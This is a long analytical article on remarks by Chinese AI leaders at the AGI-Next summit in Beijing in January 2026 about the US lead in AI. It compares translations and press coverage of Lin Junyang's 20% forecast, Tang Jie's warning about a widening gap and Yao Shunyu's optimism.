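# What Chinese AI leaders said about the US lead at the AGI-Next summit of January 2026, and how it has held up

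## The summit, the speakers and the question they were asked

AGI-Next was an artificial intelligence (AI) conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Its name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Senior figures from four Chinese developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, spoke about the state of their field. The last question of the panel discussion was how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI in three to five years.

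The transcripts show that the panellists disagreed about whether the US lead would last, although several news organisations reported their answers as a joint admission that it would. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead at 20%, while Yao Shunyu of Tencent called it quite high. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, had warned earlier in the day that the gap with the United States might be growing, but he gave no odds. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI gave a talk and did not sit on the panel.

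The Beijing Key Laboratory of Foundation Models at Tsinghua University initiated the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), one of three English versions of the discussion. Another, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), names Tsinghua and Zhipu as joint hosts. Tang, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's founder, brought the guests together.

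Zhipu's shares had begun trading in Hong Kong on 8 January, two days before the summit, and MiniMax, another Chinese AI start-up, listed in the same week. *China is closing in on US tech lead despite constraints* (2026), an agency story in TechCentral, reported that both had strong debuts and that the Chinese government was speeding up such listings to build domestic alternatives to US technology. As the founder of a newly listed company, Tang had a strong interest in sounding confident, which is some reason to take his warning seriously.

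DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, sent nobody, so the summit did not include its view. A year earlier, the company had startled the industry with a cheap model that rivalled American ones. The Chinese blogger who published the transcript that ChinaTalk translated wrote that everyone knew why DeepSeek was absent. ChinaTalk's editors took this to mean that it was busy finishing a new model.

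### How companies build and run these models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its parameters according to the reward it receives. The speakers call each of these a "paradigm", meaning a basic way of making models more capable.

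Tang gave an example of reinforcement learning from his own company. In July 2025 Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model, and users asked it to write a playable version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single sentence. The games they got were full of bugs. Zhipu's engineers then gathered many programming environments in which software can automatically check whether code works, and they used the results as the reward in further training.

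All of this takes compute, the processing power that companies use to train, test and run models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called serving. A chip cannot run an experiment while it is serving customers, and Lin's answer on the panel relied heavily on this constraint. In the translations he speaks of "delivery", which probably also includes other work promised to customers.

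Lin also compared the two countries' compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Tang's account of Chinese universities illustrates the scale. He recalled that a year or two before the summit, industry had ten thousand GPUs where a university had one or none, a difference of four orders of magnitude. By the start of 2026, he thought the difference might be down to a factor of ten.

The last distinction is between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The speakers' term for open-weight is "open source". Lin said his team had built one of its smallest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, for in-house tests, and he thought it almost unusable. The team released it after a junior colleague argued that many master's and doctoral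 students could not afford to experiment on the version with 7 billion parameters and would otherwise graduate late. Chinese developers have released many of their best models as open-weight, while the leading American models are mostly closed. Tang's warning about the gap started from that difference.

### Who spoke

The posts given here are those the speakers held in January 2026.

Tang Jie had spent about twenty years at Tsinghua. Before working on language models, he built AMiner, a search and data-mining system for academic literature. In 2019 he and his colleagues paused successful work in other areas of machine learning to spin Zhipu off from the university. Tang is the company's chief scientist. Zhipu, called Knowledge Atlas in some English texts, makes the GLM family of models and, according to ChinaTalk, works mainly for state customers.

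Yang Zhilin, the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, gave a technical keynote on training models well on limited data. His main example was Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters. He took no part in the panel, so counting him among those who doubted or predicted a Chinese lead is guesswork.

Lin Junyang, whom the English-language press usually calls Justin Lin, was the technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. He had worked on large models at Alibaba since at least 2021, and his team had been releasing open-weight models since August 2023. Qwen is closely tied to Alibaba's cloud-computing business, so much of its work follows what cloud customers need. Lin made the summit's best-known forecast while he was head of the Qwen team, which he no longer runs. Press reports later in 2026 said he was leaving Alibaba.

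Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, joined by video link in his first public appearance since moving to Tencent, the owner of WeChat. The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* gives his title as chief AI scientist in the office of Tencent's chief executive and president. He was the only panellist the moderator questioned as someone with experience of both Silicon Valley and Chinese laboratories. He was new to his job and had few results at Tencent to defend.

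The fourth panellist, Yang Qiang, came from academia and did not represent a model developer. ChinaTalk lists his affiliation as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He is known for federated learning, a method that lets several institutions train a model together without pooling their private data.

Li Guangmi, who runs the technology investment firm Shixiang, moderated the panel. He closed it with his own appeal for more money and compute for young Chinese researchers, hoping that a few of them would become China's equivalents of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI.

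Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the closing speech. He is decades older than the others and joked that the next generation had replaced him long ago. Nobody asked him the question about China's chances.

### The question and the answers

In ChinaTalk's translation, Li asked how likely it was that in three to five years "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team". He also asked what would have to happen for China to turn from a follower into a leader.

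Read literally, the first part sets a high bar. It requires a single Chinese company to be in first place in the period from January 2029 to January 2031, so it would not be enough for China to draw level, or to have ten very good laboratories but no outstanding one. But Li did not say how to identify the most advanced company. It could be the one with the most capable model, the most important discoveries or the largest business. Geopolitechs and the third English version, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), widen the range further by using "leading" instead of "most advanced".

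Zhang made a related complaint about the term "AGI" in his closing speech. He thought definitions such as the one he attributed to Elon Musk, under which machines can do more than 70% of what humans can do, were impossible to test, and that this was why some people call AGI easy and others call it impossible. Part of the disagreement on the panel may have the same cause, since Yao's answer included the market for business software, while Yang Qiang talked almost entirely about applications and Lin mostly about research.

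The table follows the order in which the panellists answered. The wording is ChinaTalk's except where the table says otherwise.

| Speaker | Part in the summit | View of China's chances | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Panel, by video link | "Quite high"; he is "fairly optimistic", with conditions concerning chipmaking, the business market and willingness to take risks | None |
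| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | Keynote and panel | Not very large, but real | 20%, which he called "already very optimistic" |
| Yang Qiang, academic | Panel | No probability; he expects consumer applications to flourish and business ones to catch up quickly | None |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Keynote and panel | A research gap exists and conditions in China are improving; in his keynote, the gap "might still be widening" | None |
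| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Keynote only | Li did not ask him | None |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua | Closing speech | Li did not ask him | None |

Only Lin gave a number. He first called the question dangerous and said that one is not supposed to pour cold water on an occasion like this. He then discussed compute and attitudes to risk, and concluded that the probability was small but real. When Li pressed him for a figure, Lin checked that he meant a percentage and said 20%. This seems to be an informed estimate made on the spot, not a calculation. Li did not press the others for a number, so the lack of figures from them does not show that they were more evasive or less sure.

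Yao's answer is less precise than Lin's. In Geopolitechs' text, he is "very optimistic" and says a Chinese lead is "highly likely". ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn both have him calling the probability "quite high", and this milder phrase is safer to use because two translations agree on it. "Quite high" could mean 40% or 70%, but either would be a real disagreement with Lin's estimate of one in five.

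### What the press made of it

None of the English texts is a perfect record. ChinaTalk's editors worked from a Chinese transcript by Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, and cut its forty pages by about half. Wallstreetcn's text is a rough English translation of one from the Chinese technology outlet Quantum Bit, and at one point it mistranslates compute as "computers". Geopolitechs' version of the panel is fuller than ChinaTalk's in places but smooths the speakers' phrasing. Where all three agree, they are still a better guide than any news story, and all three quote Lin as saying 20% or about 20%.

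Much of the press reported a figure below 20%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that Lin put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic at "less than 20 percent", though Li's question named neither company. 3DTested's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance* traces the same figure to Bloomberg. The lower figure may not be careless reporting, because an analysis by John Liu in the newspaper Egypt Independent quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" and then has him adding that 20% was already very optimistic. Lin may well have said both, and the Chinese transcribers may have edited out the first phrase. The difference matters little, since someone who calls 20% very optimistic is offering it as close to a ceiling.

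Wallstreetcn's summary, printed above the transcript, departs much further from what Lin said. It attributes the number to "several core figures" and presents it as the chance that China will lead the next paradigm. In the transcript, only Lin gives the number, in reply to a question about companies.

Tang's warning also became stronger in some reports. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that the gap "might still be widening". Wallstreetcn has him saying that it may not be narrowing and could even be widening, and Geopolitechs quotes him as saying only that it may not have narrowed. Tang was cautioning against excitement over Chinese open-weight models, and he gave no measurement of the gap. Semafor's headline, *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026), drops the "might" and attributes the warning to Chinese AI leaders in general. Semafor also reported that officials from Alibaba,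 Tencent and Zhipu cautioned that the sector lacked the resources to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. Tencent's speaker, Yao, did list serious obstacles, but he had just called a Chinese lead quite probable.

Press reports on the summit carried opposite headlines. Liu and Huang, in *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, reported for Bloomberg that prominent figures thought China unlikely to eclipse the United States any time soon. Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, wrote for the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the gap with the best closed American models remained wide and could expand. But Chen (2026), in *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints*, reported for Reuters that growing risk-taking and innovation could help China narrow the gap, although it was held back by a lack of advanced chipmaking tools. The transcripts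 offer support for each account. Bloomberg's opening fits what Lin and Tang said, while the Reuters story is closer to Yao's remarks and to the second half of Tang's panel answer, where he praised a younger generation that dares to take risks. The "is closing in" of the Reuters headline is a stronger claim than the story's own, which is that China "can narrow" the gap.

The remaining discrepancy concerns export controls, the US rules that limit which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. Semafor and The Decoder both reported that the speakers cited these controls as a constraint. In the three English versions of the panel's answers, no speaker mentions the controls or Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Yao named lithography (using light to print circuit patterns on silicon), production capacity and software as constraints, and Lin named compute. A reporter could fairly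 infer export controls from this, because they are a large part of why Chinese companies lack the best lithography machines and chips. Someone may also have raised the controls in a conversation outside the panel.

Semafor quoted an unnamed analyst who suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. If so, they did so very indirectly. On stage, Tang asked the state for a better business environment, so that people like Lin could spend less time on delivery and more on research. Li, the moderator, made the open appeal for compute, and he addressed it to anyone with resources and capital to invest.

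## The case that the US lead will last: Tang Jie and Lin Junyang

Tang and Lin gave different reasons for caution. Tang argued that China's success with open-weight models is weak evidence about how far it is from the best American models. Lin argued that American companies have far more compute for finding new methods. Tang was describing the position in January 2026 and Lin was forecasting, so either could be right without the other. The gap could widen for a year and then close, or shrink to almost nothing without China ever taking the lead.

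### Tang's warning about open-weight success

Tang said in his keynote that the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening, "because American large models are mostly still closed-source". He warned that recent open-weight releases might excite people into thinking that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. In ChinaTalk's translation, he added that Chinese developers were "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good". The warning took up only a few sentences, between his account of Zhipu's 2025 models and a list of research problems for 2026.

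Tang left most of his reasoning unstated, but it is easy to reconstruct. When a Chinese company publishes a model's parameters, people download the model, test it and rank it against other downloadable models. Many of its strongest rivals are also Chinese, because the leading American companies keep most of their best models closed. Tang described GLM, Qwen and Kimi as constantly overtaking one another, and said GLM-4.5 was in front on the day Zhipu released it. The best closed American models are not part of this ranking, so their lead can grow without affecting it.

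Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose that on some test the best closed American model scores 80, the best open-weight American model 72 and the best Chinese model, also open-weight, 70. A year later the scores are 95, 75 and 80, in the same order. The Chinese model is now the best open-weight model, but it trails the closed American model by 15 points, up from 10.

Tang's argument shows that open-weight models could succeed even while the gap widens, not that the gap is widening. Anyone who pays for access to a closed model can give it the same tests as an open-weight one, so keeping a released model closed hides how it was built but little about what it can do. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, but so may Chinese companies. For the true gap to be growing faster than the visible one, the hidden part of the American lead would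 have to be growing. Tang offered no evidence that it is, and he said only that the gap "might" be widening.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, later described much the same pattern. He visited Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and several other Chinese developers in April 2026. That July the Chinese business site Huxiu republished his interview with the outlet Silicon Valley 101 as *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (虎嗅网, 2026). Lambert thought that the United States had lost the lead in open-weight models in the summer of 2025, and that the best ones now came from Moonshot and Zhipu. But he put the best American models months ahead overall, and he expected the generally accepted gap to grow over the next twelve months.

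The strongest evidence against Tang's warning comes from October 2026, when China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a test, and we can't tell from a 3% difference how many months the weaker model needs to catch up.

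### The research gap and Tang's three openings

On the panel, Tang talked more about laboratories than models. In ChinaTalk's version, he acknowledged a gap in research, "especially in enterprise AI labs", while in Geopolitechs's version the gap was in "foundational research". Both would be right if he meant that Chinese companies do too little basic research, which would fit his view that universities were finally getting enough GPUs to contribute.

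He then named three things in China's favour, beginning with people. He thought researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s were far better than earlier generations and willing to take big risks, and gave Lin, Yao and the Kimi team as examples. Tang joked that his own generation was the unluckiest, because the previous one was still working and the next had already taken over.

His next hope was that conditions were improving, by which he meant the national setting, competition between large and small firms, the difficulties of start-ups and the business climate in general. He used Lin as an example of what needed to change, but the translations differ on whether delivery work was tying up Lin himself (ChinaTalk) or the compute (Geopolitechs).

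Finally, Tang said that conditions would never be perfect, and that if Chinese researchers stubbornly kept going, they might be the ones who made it to the end.

These are reasons why the gap might close later, and Tang did not claim that it had started to. They are mostly about character, and although courage and persistence may lead a laboratory to choose harder problems, they don't supply the chips to work on them. Only his point about conditions addresses the chip shortage, and it relied on what Lin had just said. Tang was sure that someone would find a new paradigm in 2026, and he hoped it would be Zhipu, but he admitted that it might not be. He thought China was behind and perhaps falling further behind, but he declined to say how the race would end.

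### Lin's argument about research compute

Lin thought that total US compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude. As far as he could see, OpenAI and other American developers also put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while in China "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

The two differences multiply. Suppose an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese rival and uses half of it for research, meaning experiments and training, while the Chinese company has a fifth of its compute left for research after delivery. The American company then has 25 times as much compute for research. If it has 100 times as much compute overall, the ratio is 250. Lin gave no shares, so these are invented, but they show why he thought the use of compute mattered as well as the amount.

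There are two reasons to treat his premises with care. Lin had inside knowledge of Alibaba but not of OpenAI. He also compared countries, although Li had asked about a single company. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could still have one well-equipped laboratory if it concentrated its chips there, and Lin did not discuss that possibility.

His argument is mainly about who will find the next important method, not who has the better product today. A good product requires a good model and enough chips to serve it, and Chinese companies have managed that with methods others had already shown to work. Finding a new method is more wasteful because most ideas fail, and often nobody can tell which ones will fail without running the experiment at a reasonable size. A company that follows can skip many of those failures because the leader's success has shown it where to look. So it can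 come close to the leader on every test and still depend on the leader for its next direction.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a good example. In a March 2026 essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin credits OpenAI's o1 with showing that a developer could train this ability and offer it to users, and DeepSeek's R1 with proving that other laboratories could reproduce the method and scale it up. R1 was a great success for a Chinese company, but an American company had released a reasoning model first.

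Lin's team ran pretraining experiments on an in-house Qwen test model with 1.8 billion parameters because it lacked the compute to run them all on the 7-billion version. The compute needed to train on a given amount of data rises roughly in line with the number of parameters, so the team could run about four small experiments in place of one large one. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, or the reverse, and a team that can seldom run the large experiment will find out late or never. Lambert saw the same problem on his visits. In the interview that 虎嗅网 republished, he said that Chinese laboratories' smaller supply of compute limited their room for trial and error with new model designs.

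A popular model can make the chip shortage worse, because each request uses chips that could have run experiments. An American company can spend the extra revenue on more chips, but this is harder for a Chinese company, which cannot freely buy the best ones. Open-weight releases reduce the load somewhat, since many users then run the model on their own machines. But Qwen also had to serve Alibaba's cloud customers, who expect Alibaba to run the models for them.

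### The advantages of being poor

Lin asked whether innovation comes from laboratories rich in compute or from poor ones, and he gave the poor ones a real chance. Rich laboratories, he said, sometimes waste GPUs by training many things that prove useless. Poor ones have to optimise their algorithms together with their infrastructure, the machines and software that run them. Engineers who are short of memory, for example, may choose a model design that needs less of it and then rewrite the software to suit that design. A laboratory with plenty of chips has little incentive to do this because it can use more chips instead.

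He then went further and asked whether engineers could design the next generation of models and chips together. A chip's design determines how much data it can hold near its processors, how fast it can move that data and which calculations it does quickly. If the designers know what kind of model the chip will run, they can leave out what the model doesn't need and use the space for what it does. Lin had learned at Alibaba that the difficulty is time.

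In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked Lin whether large models would still be Transformers, and still be multimodal, in three years, which was how long the team needed to bring out a chip. The Transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models, and a multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba in three years.

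Five years later he was still there, and the models were still multimodal Transformers. He told the audience that he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder. He said that he couldn't follow the chip engineers' explanations and they couldn't understand his, so they missed the opportunity. He hoped that another might come, and that poverty might force people to take it.

The story supports Lin's hope only in part. It shows that a Chinese company making both models and chips had the chance to design them together, and that the obstacle was communication, which a company can fix. But the forecast that would have helped the chip team looks easy only in hindsight. If researchers had replaced the Transformer in 2023, a chip built closely around it would have been a costly mistake. Rich companies can also design chips and models together. Google has designed its own AI chips for about a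 decade and trains its Gemini models on them. And a Chinese company with an excellent design still needs a factory that can make the chip in large numbers, which depends on lithography, the problem Yao had raised.

Lin also gave some weight to attitudes to risk. He thought Americans have a very strong taste for it. Many wealthy people invested in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents. He believed wealthy people in China would not have done so, because they prefer safe things. He was more hopeful about the young members of his own team, who he thought were becoming more willing to take risks, and like Tang he expected a better business environment to help. He reached his 20% after considering all of this along with the comparison of compute, so the figure already includes the advantages of scarcity and needs no further adjustment for them.

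### What a 20% forecast means

Lin's 20% estimate covered all Chinese companies together, so his estimate for Alibaba alone must have been lower, unless he thought no other Chinese company had any chance.

The forecast is about who comes first, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gap. If ten equally good companies were competing, two of them Chinese, and luck decided which one was ahead in 2030, the chance of a Chinese company leading would be 20%, even with no national gap. Lin's remarks about compute make clear that he did not see the race this way, but someone who did could give the same number. For the same reason, news that Chinese models have drawn closer does not by itself make 20% too low.

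A win on one test would not settle the matter either, because Zhipu's rank in June 2026 depended on the measure. Its GLM-5.2 model came first in the world on a reasoning ranking called BridgeBench, according to the Chinese AI news outlet Xin Zhiyuan (新智元, *清华唐杰正面硬刚马斯克*, 2026). It beat Claude Fable 5, the flagship model of the American developer Anthropic. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that GLM-5.2 was second to Fable 5 in a ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a program that users see. The article also reported that an index from the firm Artificial Analysis placed Zhipu third among the world's AI laboratories, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

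A reasonable standard for leading would be to have the best model across a wide range of work for some months, not just win one ranking, or to develop a new method that other companies then copy. Lin's argument fits the second part of that standard especially well because it is about research. Some reports made a breakthrough part of the forecast itself. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg, described the event as a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs" and put Lin's odds at less than 20%. The English transcripts contain no such condition. If Lin meant to include it, the two figures are easy to reconcile, since the chance of taking the lead through a breakthrough cannot be higher than the chance of taking it by any route.

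Whatever happens by January 2031 will not prove Lin right or wrong, since an event with a 20% probability still happens one time in five. The result will be some evidence, though. If a reader had trusted Lin and an imaginary forecaster who said 50% equally at the start, the reader should end up about 71% confident in the other forecaster if a Chinese company takes the lead, and about 62% confident in Lin if none does. Checking whether the things Lin calls 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time would take a long series of forecasts, and he has made only this one.

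Testing his reasons is more useful and can be done before 2029. His estimate should go up if the difference in compute shrinks, if Chinese companies free much more of their compute for research, or if a Chinese laboratory introduces a method that American ones adopt.

### Why they might have wanted to sound cautious

Zhipu's new stock listing gave Tang a reason to sound confident. Business Today reported that Zhipu and MiniMax had raised more than $1 billion between them and that Zhipu's shares were already up 36%. But a warning can also help a founder by lowering expectations before the next model comes out and giving the state and investors a reason to pay for more research.

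Lin's position was different. He ran a research team in a company that also had cloud customers to supply, so he had a motive to stress the chip shortage: he stood to gain if anyone at Alibaba or in government decided that research deserved more chips. But he also knew about the shortage at first hand, and his remarks are equally consistent with his simply describing his work. Lambert, whose budget does not depend on Beijing or Alibaba, found widespread anxiety about compute in the laboratories he visited.

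Lin also seems to have cared less about the ranking than the question assumed. In Geopolitechs' fuller text, Li asks whether he is afraid of the widening compute gap. Lin answers that people in the field can't let themselves be afraid, and that he can accept not being the best in the world as long as his team's models solve real problems and create value for society. This sounds sincere and would explain why he could give low odds without embarrassment, but it would also be convenient for someone who expects to lose. We can't tell from the transcripts whether he meant it, and the argument about compute doesn't depend on that.

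### What Tang and Lin have said since January

By June 2026 Tang sounded far more confident. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied to a post on X asking when China might have a rival to Claude Fable 5, and guessed the first quarter of 2027. Tang answered that it "won't take that long", which Shen took to mean before the end of 2026. About a week before this exchange, according to 新智元, the US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 that shut out Chinese users, and Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 a day later.

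Tang's June reply differs in tone from his January warning but doesn't contradict it. In June he predicted that Chinese developers would soon match one existing model, whereas in January he was talking about their distance from a US frontier that keeps advancing. Fable 5 was already available in mid-June, so a Chinese model that matched it in the last days of December would be at least six months behind, and Anthropic could have released something better by then. The change in tone also makes it harder to explain his views simply by his interests, because he was the founder of the same listed company both times.

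In July he told his staff in an internal memo that Zhipu would put research towards AGI ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* quotes the memo as saying "Anything short of the summit is failure." TechNode (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, lists the plan's four technical priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". This looks like an attempt to close the gap he had described on the panel by moving effort from delivery to research. However, the memo only states an intention, and Zhipu will still have to serve its customers.

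Tang also defended openness that month. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on an internal memo in which he wrote that the most advanced AI should stay broadly accessible and that security comes from participation, sharing and oversight. The Chinese government was then considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open-weight models. In January, Tang had mocked the comfort that Chinese developers took from open releases. These views are compatible, since openness may be good for the world and still be a poor measure of who is ahead.

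Lin does not appear to have publicly revised his 20% estimate. He left Alibaba around March 2026, and in August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI agents for digital and physical tasks. The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG led the investment, and Tencent and the Shanghai Future Industry Fund also invested, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). Dina's *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (2026) notes that the Shanghai Future Industry Fund is a state fund. By November the company had raised more money at a valuation of $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

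That counts against his claim that wealthy people in China prefer safe things, but it is only one case. Backing the former head of Qwen is also much less risky than backing an unknown, and the investment is not evidence that he has found a way around the shortage of compute.

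## The case that a Chinese company could lead: Yao Shunyu and Yang Qiang

Yao answered before Lin did. In ChinaTalk's translation, he called the probability that a Chinese company could lead "actually quite high". His first reason was that whenever someone discovers something, China can reproduce it very quickly and often does better in specific areas, as he said had happened repeatedly in manufacturing and electric vehicles.

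He then listed what would have to go right: better chipmaking, better software for Chinese chips, a stronger business market and more researchers willing to take risks. He did not say whether "quite high" assumed that China would solve these problems or allowed for the chance that it wouldn't. If, for example, all four things were necessary, each were 70% likely and they didn't depend on each other, the chance of getting all four would be 24%, which is close to Lin's estimate. Yao probably meant something higher, since he said only that solving the hardware and software problems would be "a huge help".

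### What would have to go right

Yao's first worry was that compute might become the bottleneck. He thought China was strong in electricity and infrastructure but weak in production capacity, especially lithography, and in the software ecosystem around its chips.

Lithography matters because finer circuit patterns let a chipmaker fit more transistors on a chip, and the chip then uses less energy for each calculation. A factory without the most advanced machines can print some of these patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. China therefore gets worse chips and fewer of them. Plentiful electricity makes up for some of this, because a company can run a larger number of inefficient chips, but only if its suppliers can make that many.

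The software ecosystem consists of the programs that translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and the tools and experience built around them. Most AI researchers have spent their careers writing for Nvidia's chips. If the programs use a Chinese chip badly, it may do much less useful work than its specifications suggest, and engineers who spend months moving code to it have less time for experiments. This is probably an easier problem than lithography, because good engineers can fix software without machines that nobody will sell them. Each company that adopts a chip also helps improve the software for the next company.

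Yao also wanted China to have a more mature business market, or Chinese companies to compete successfully abroad. Earlier in the panel, he had explained why business customers matter with the example of an employee who earns $200,000 and has ten tasks a day. A very good model can do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six. The weaker model's mistakes also take time to find, because the employee doesn't know which tasks it got wrong and has to check them all. For this reason, he said, many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model even though a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. Ordinary consumers mostly use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't feel the difference.

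A developer with business customers can therefore turn a better model into revenue and spend it on the next model. Yao said this was very difficult to do only within China, where customers are less willing to pay, so many teams look for customers overseas.

But this argument also counts against his forecast. If businesses pay far more for the best model than for the second best, most of the revenue goes to the company already in the lead. A Chinese company would need to take the lead before it could earn the revenue that would help it do so. It could avoid this problem by charging very low prices, or by having a parent company with other sources of income, as Tencent has with games and WeChat.

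Yao thought people mattered more than chips or customers. He said China has many talented researchers, and once someone proves that something can be done, many of them enthusiastically try to do it better. But he thought China may still have too few people willing to make very risky bets or break with the existing paradigm. He blamed the economic environment, the business environment and culture, and said that whether China could lead a new paradigm "may be the core issue" it still had to solve.

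### Safe problems and leaderboards

When Li asked how research cultures differed, Yao first warned against generalising about countries. He said American labs may differ more from one another than from Chinese labs, and that Chinese labs also vary a lot. He then made two criticisms of China.

The first was that researchers prefer safe problems. Pretraining is very hard, but everyone knows it works, so a Chinese team can be confident of figuring it out within months. But nobody knows how to properly do long-term memory (keeping useful information from one task or conversation to another) or continual learning (improving from new experience without a complete retraining), or whether current methods are enough. A researcher who picks one of these problems may have nothing to show after a year, while a colleague who improves pretraining will almost certainly have a better model.

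Yao blamed timidity for only part of this. He said much of the gap might be "simply a matter of time", because OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, and a laboratory needs time to build a shared understanding of what is worth trying. But if both sides learn at the same speed, a laboratory that starts a year late remains a year behind, although the year matters less once each has ten years of experience. To catch up, Chinese laboratories would have to learn faster, perhaps by hiring people like Yao who had already worked at the leading ones.

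Yao also criticized China for giving too much weight to leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. A team trying to rank highly will work on whatever the tests measure, and unproven research rarely raises scores quickly. He made an exception for DeepSeek, which he said cared less about scores than about what was the right thing to do and what felt good or bad in real use. He also said Anthropic's Claude might not top the programming leaderboards, even though everyone knew it was one of the most usable models.

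### Yang Qiang and the example of WeChat

Yang Qiang was optimistic about how China would apply AI. He pointed out that the internet also began in the United States, but China quickly caught up and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app. He saw AI as a technology rather than a finished product, and expected talented Chinese developers to push it to its limits.

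Yang was more confident about consumer applications, where many people can try many ideas. Business applications faced the obstacles Yao had named, willingness to pay and corporate culture, but Yang thought these were changing and that China would quickly catch up there too. He recommended as a model Palantir, an American software company that sends its own engineers to work with customers. The engineers build what it calls an ontology, a structured description of the customer's people, equipment and processes, so that general software can work on that customer's particular problems. Yang said this resembled transfer learning, a method he had worked on for adapting what a system learns in one setting to another.

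WeChat supports the claim about consumer applications well. It grew in a huge home market where the government blocked Facebook and several other foreign rivals, and it succeeded by suiting Chinese users better than a foreign app could. TikTok, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is a better example of success abroad. However, neither app made China the leader in the underlying technology. People use WeChat on phones whose operating systems are made by Apple or derived from Google's, and the only Chinese alternative, from Huawei, is recent.

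Yao gave a reason why this could happen again in AI. In Geopolitechs' version of the panel, he says that a consumer product's number of daily users often has little to do with how intelligent its model is, and that the two sometimes move in opposite directions. A Chinese company could therefore build the world's most popular AI application with the second- or third-best model. That might count as leading if Li's question is read commercially, but not if it is read technically.

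### How far the comparison with electric cars goes

Electric cars are a stronger example for Yao, because Chinese companies overtook the ones they had learned from. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and later that decade researchers at the University of Texas discovered the iron-phosphate material now used in many Chinese car batteries. Chinese companies learned to make these batteries cheaply in enormous numbers. In 2025 BYD, which began as a battery maker, sold more fully electric cars than Tesla.

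It helped that the target was fairly stable. Drivers want much the same from a car as they did fifteen years ago, and batteries improve gradually, so a manufacturer can be a few years behind on some components and still sell a good car. The best AI models change much faster, so a developer that matches last year's best model has a useful product but is not in the lead.

The methods may be changing more slowly than the models, though. Yao told the panel that progress on business uses had not involved much radical innovation. Developers were steadily making models larger in pretraining and then training them further on real tasks. If that continues, Chinese companies know what to do and can compete by doing it well. But Lin's point about compute would also be strongest in that case, because a laboratory with more chips can do more of this training.

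Large-scale manufacturing also helped, because Chinese companies learned from each new battery factory how to make the next batch more cheaply. AI models have no real equivalent, since copying a finished model costs almost nothing. The AI industry does manufacture chips, but China is still trying to catch up in making them. Carmakers could also buy most of the equipment they needed, which export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from doing.

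The advantage of a large home market applies only partly to AI. China was already the world's largest car market when the state was subsidising electric models, and those buyers paid for the carmakers' learning. China also has a vast number of AI users, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot on the mainland. But those users mostly pay little, and Yao said China lacked customers who pay for the best model.

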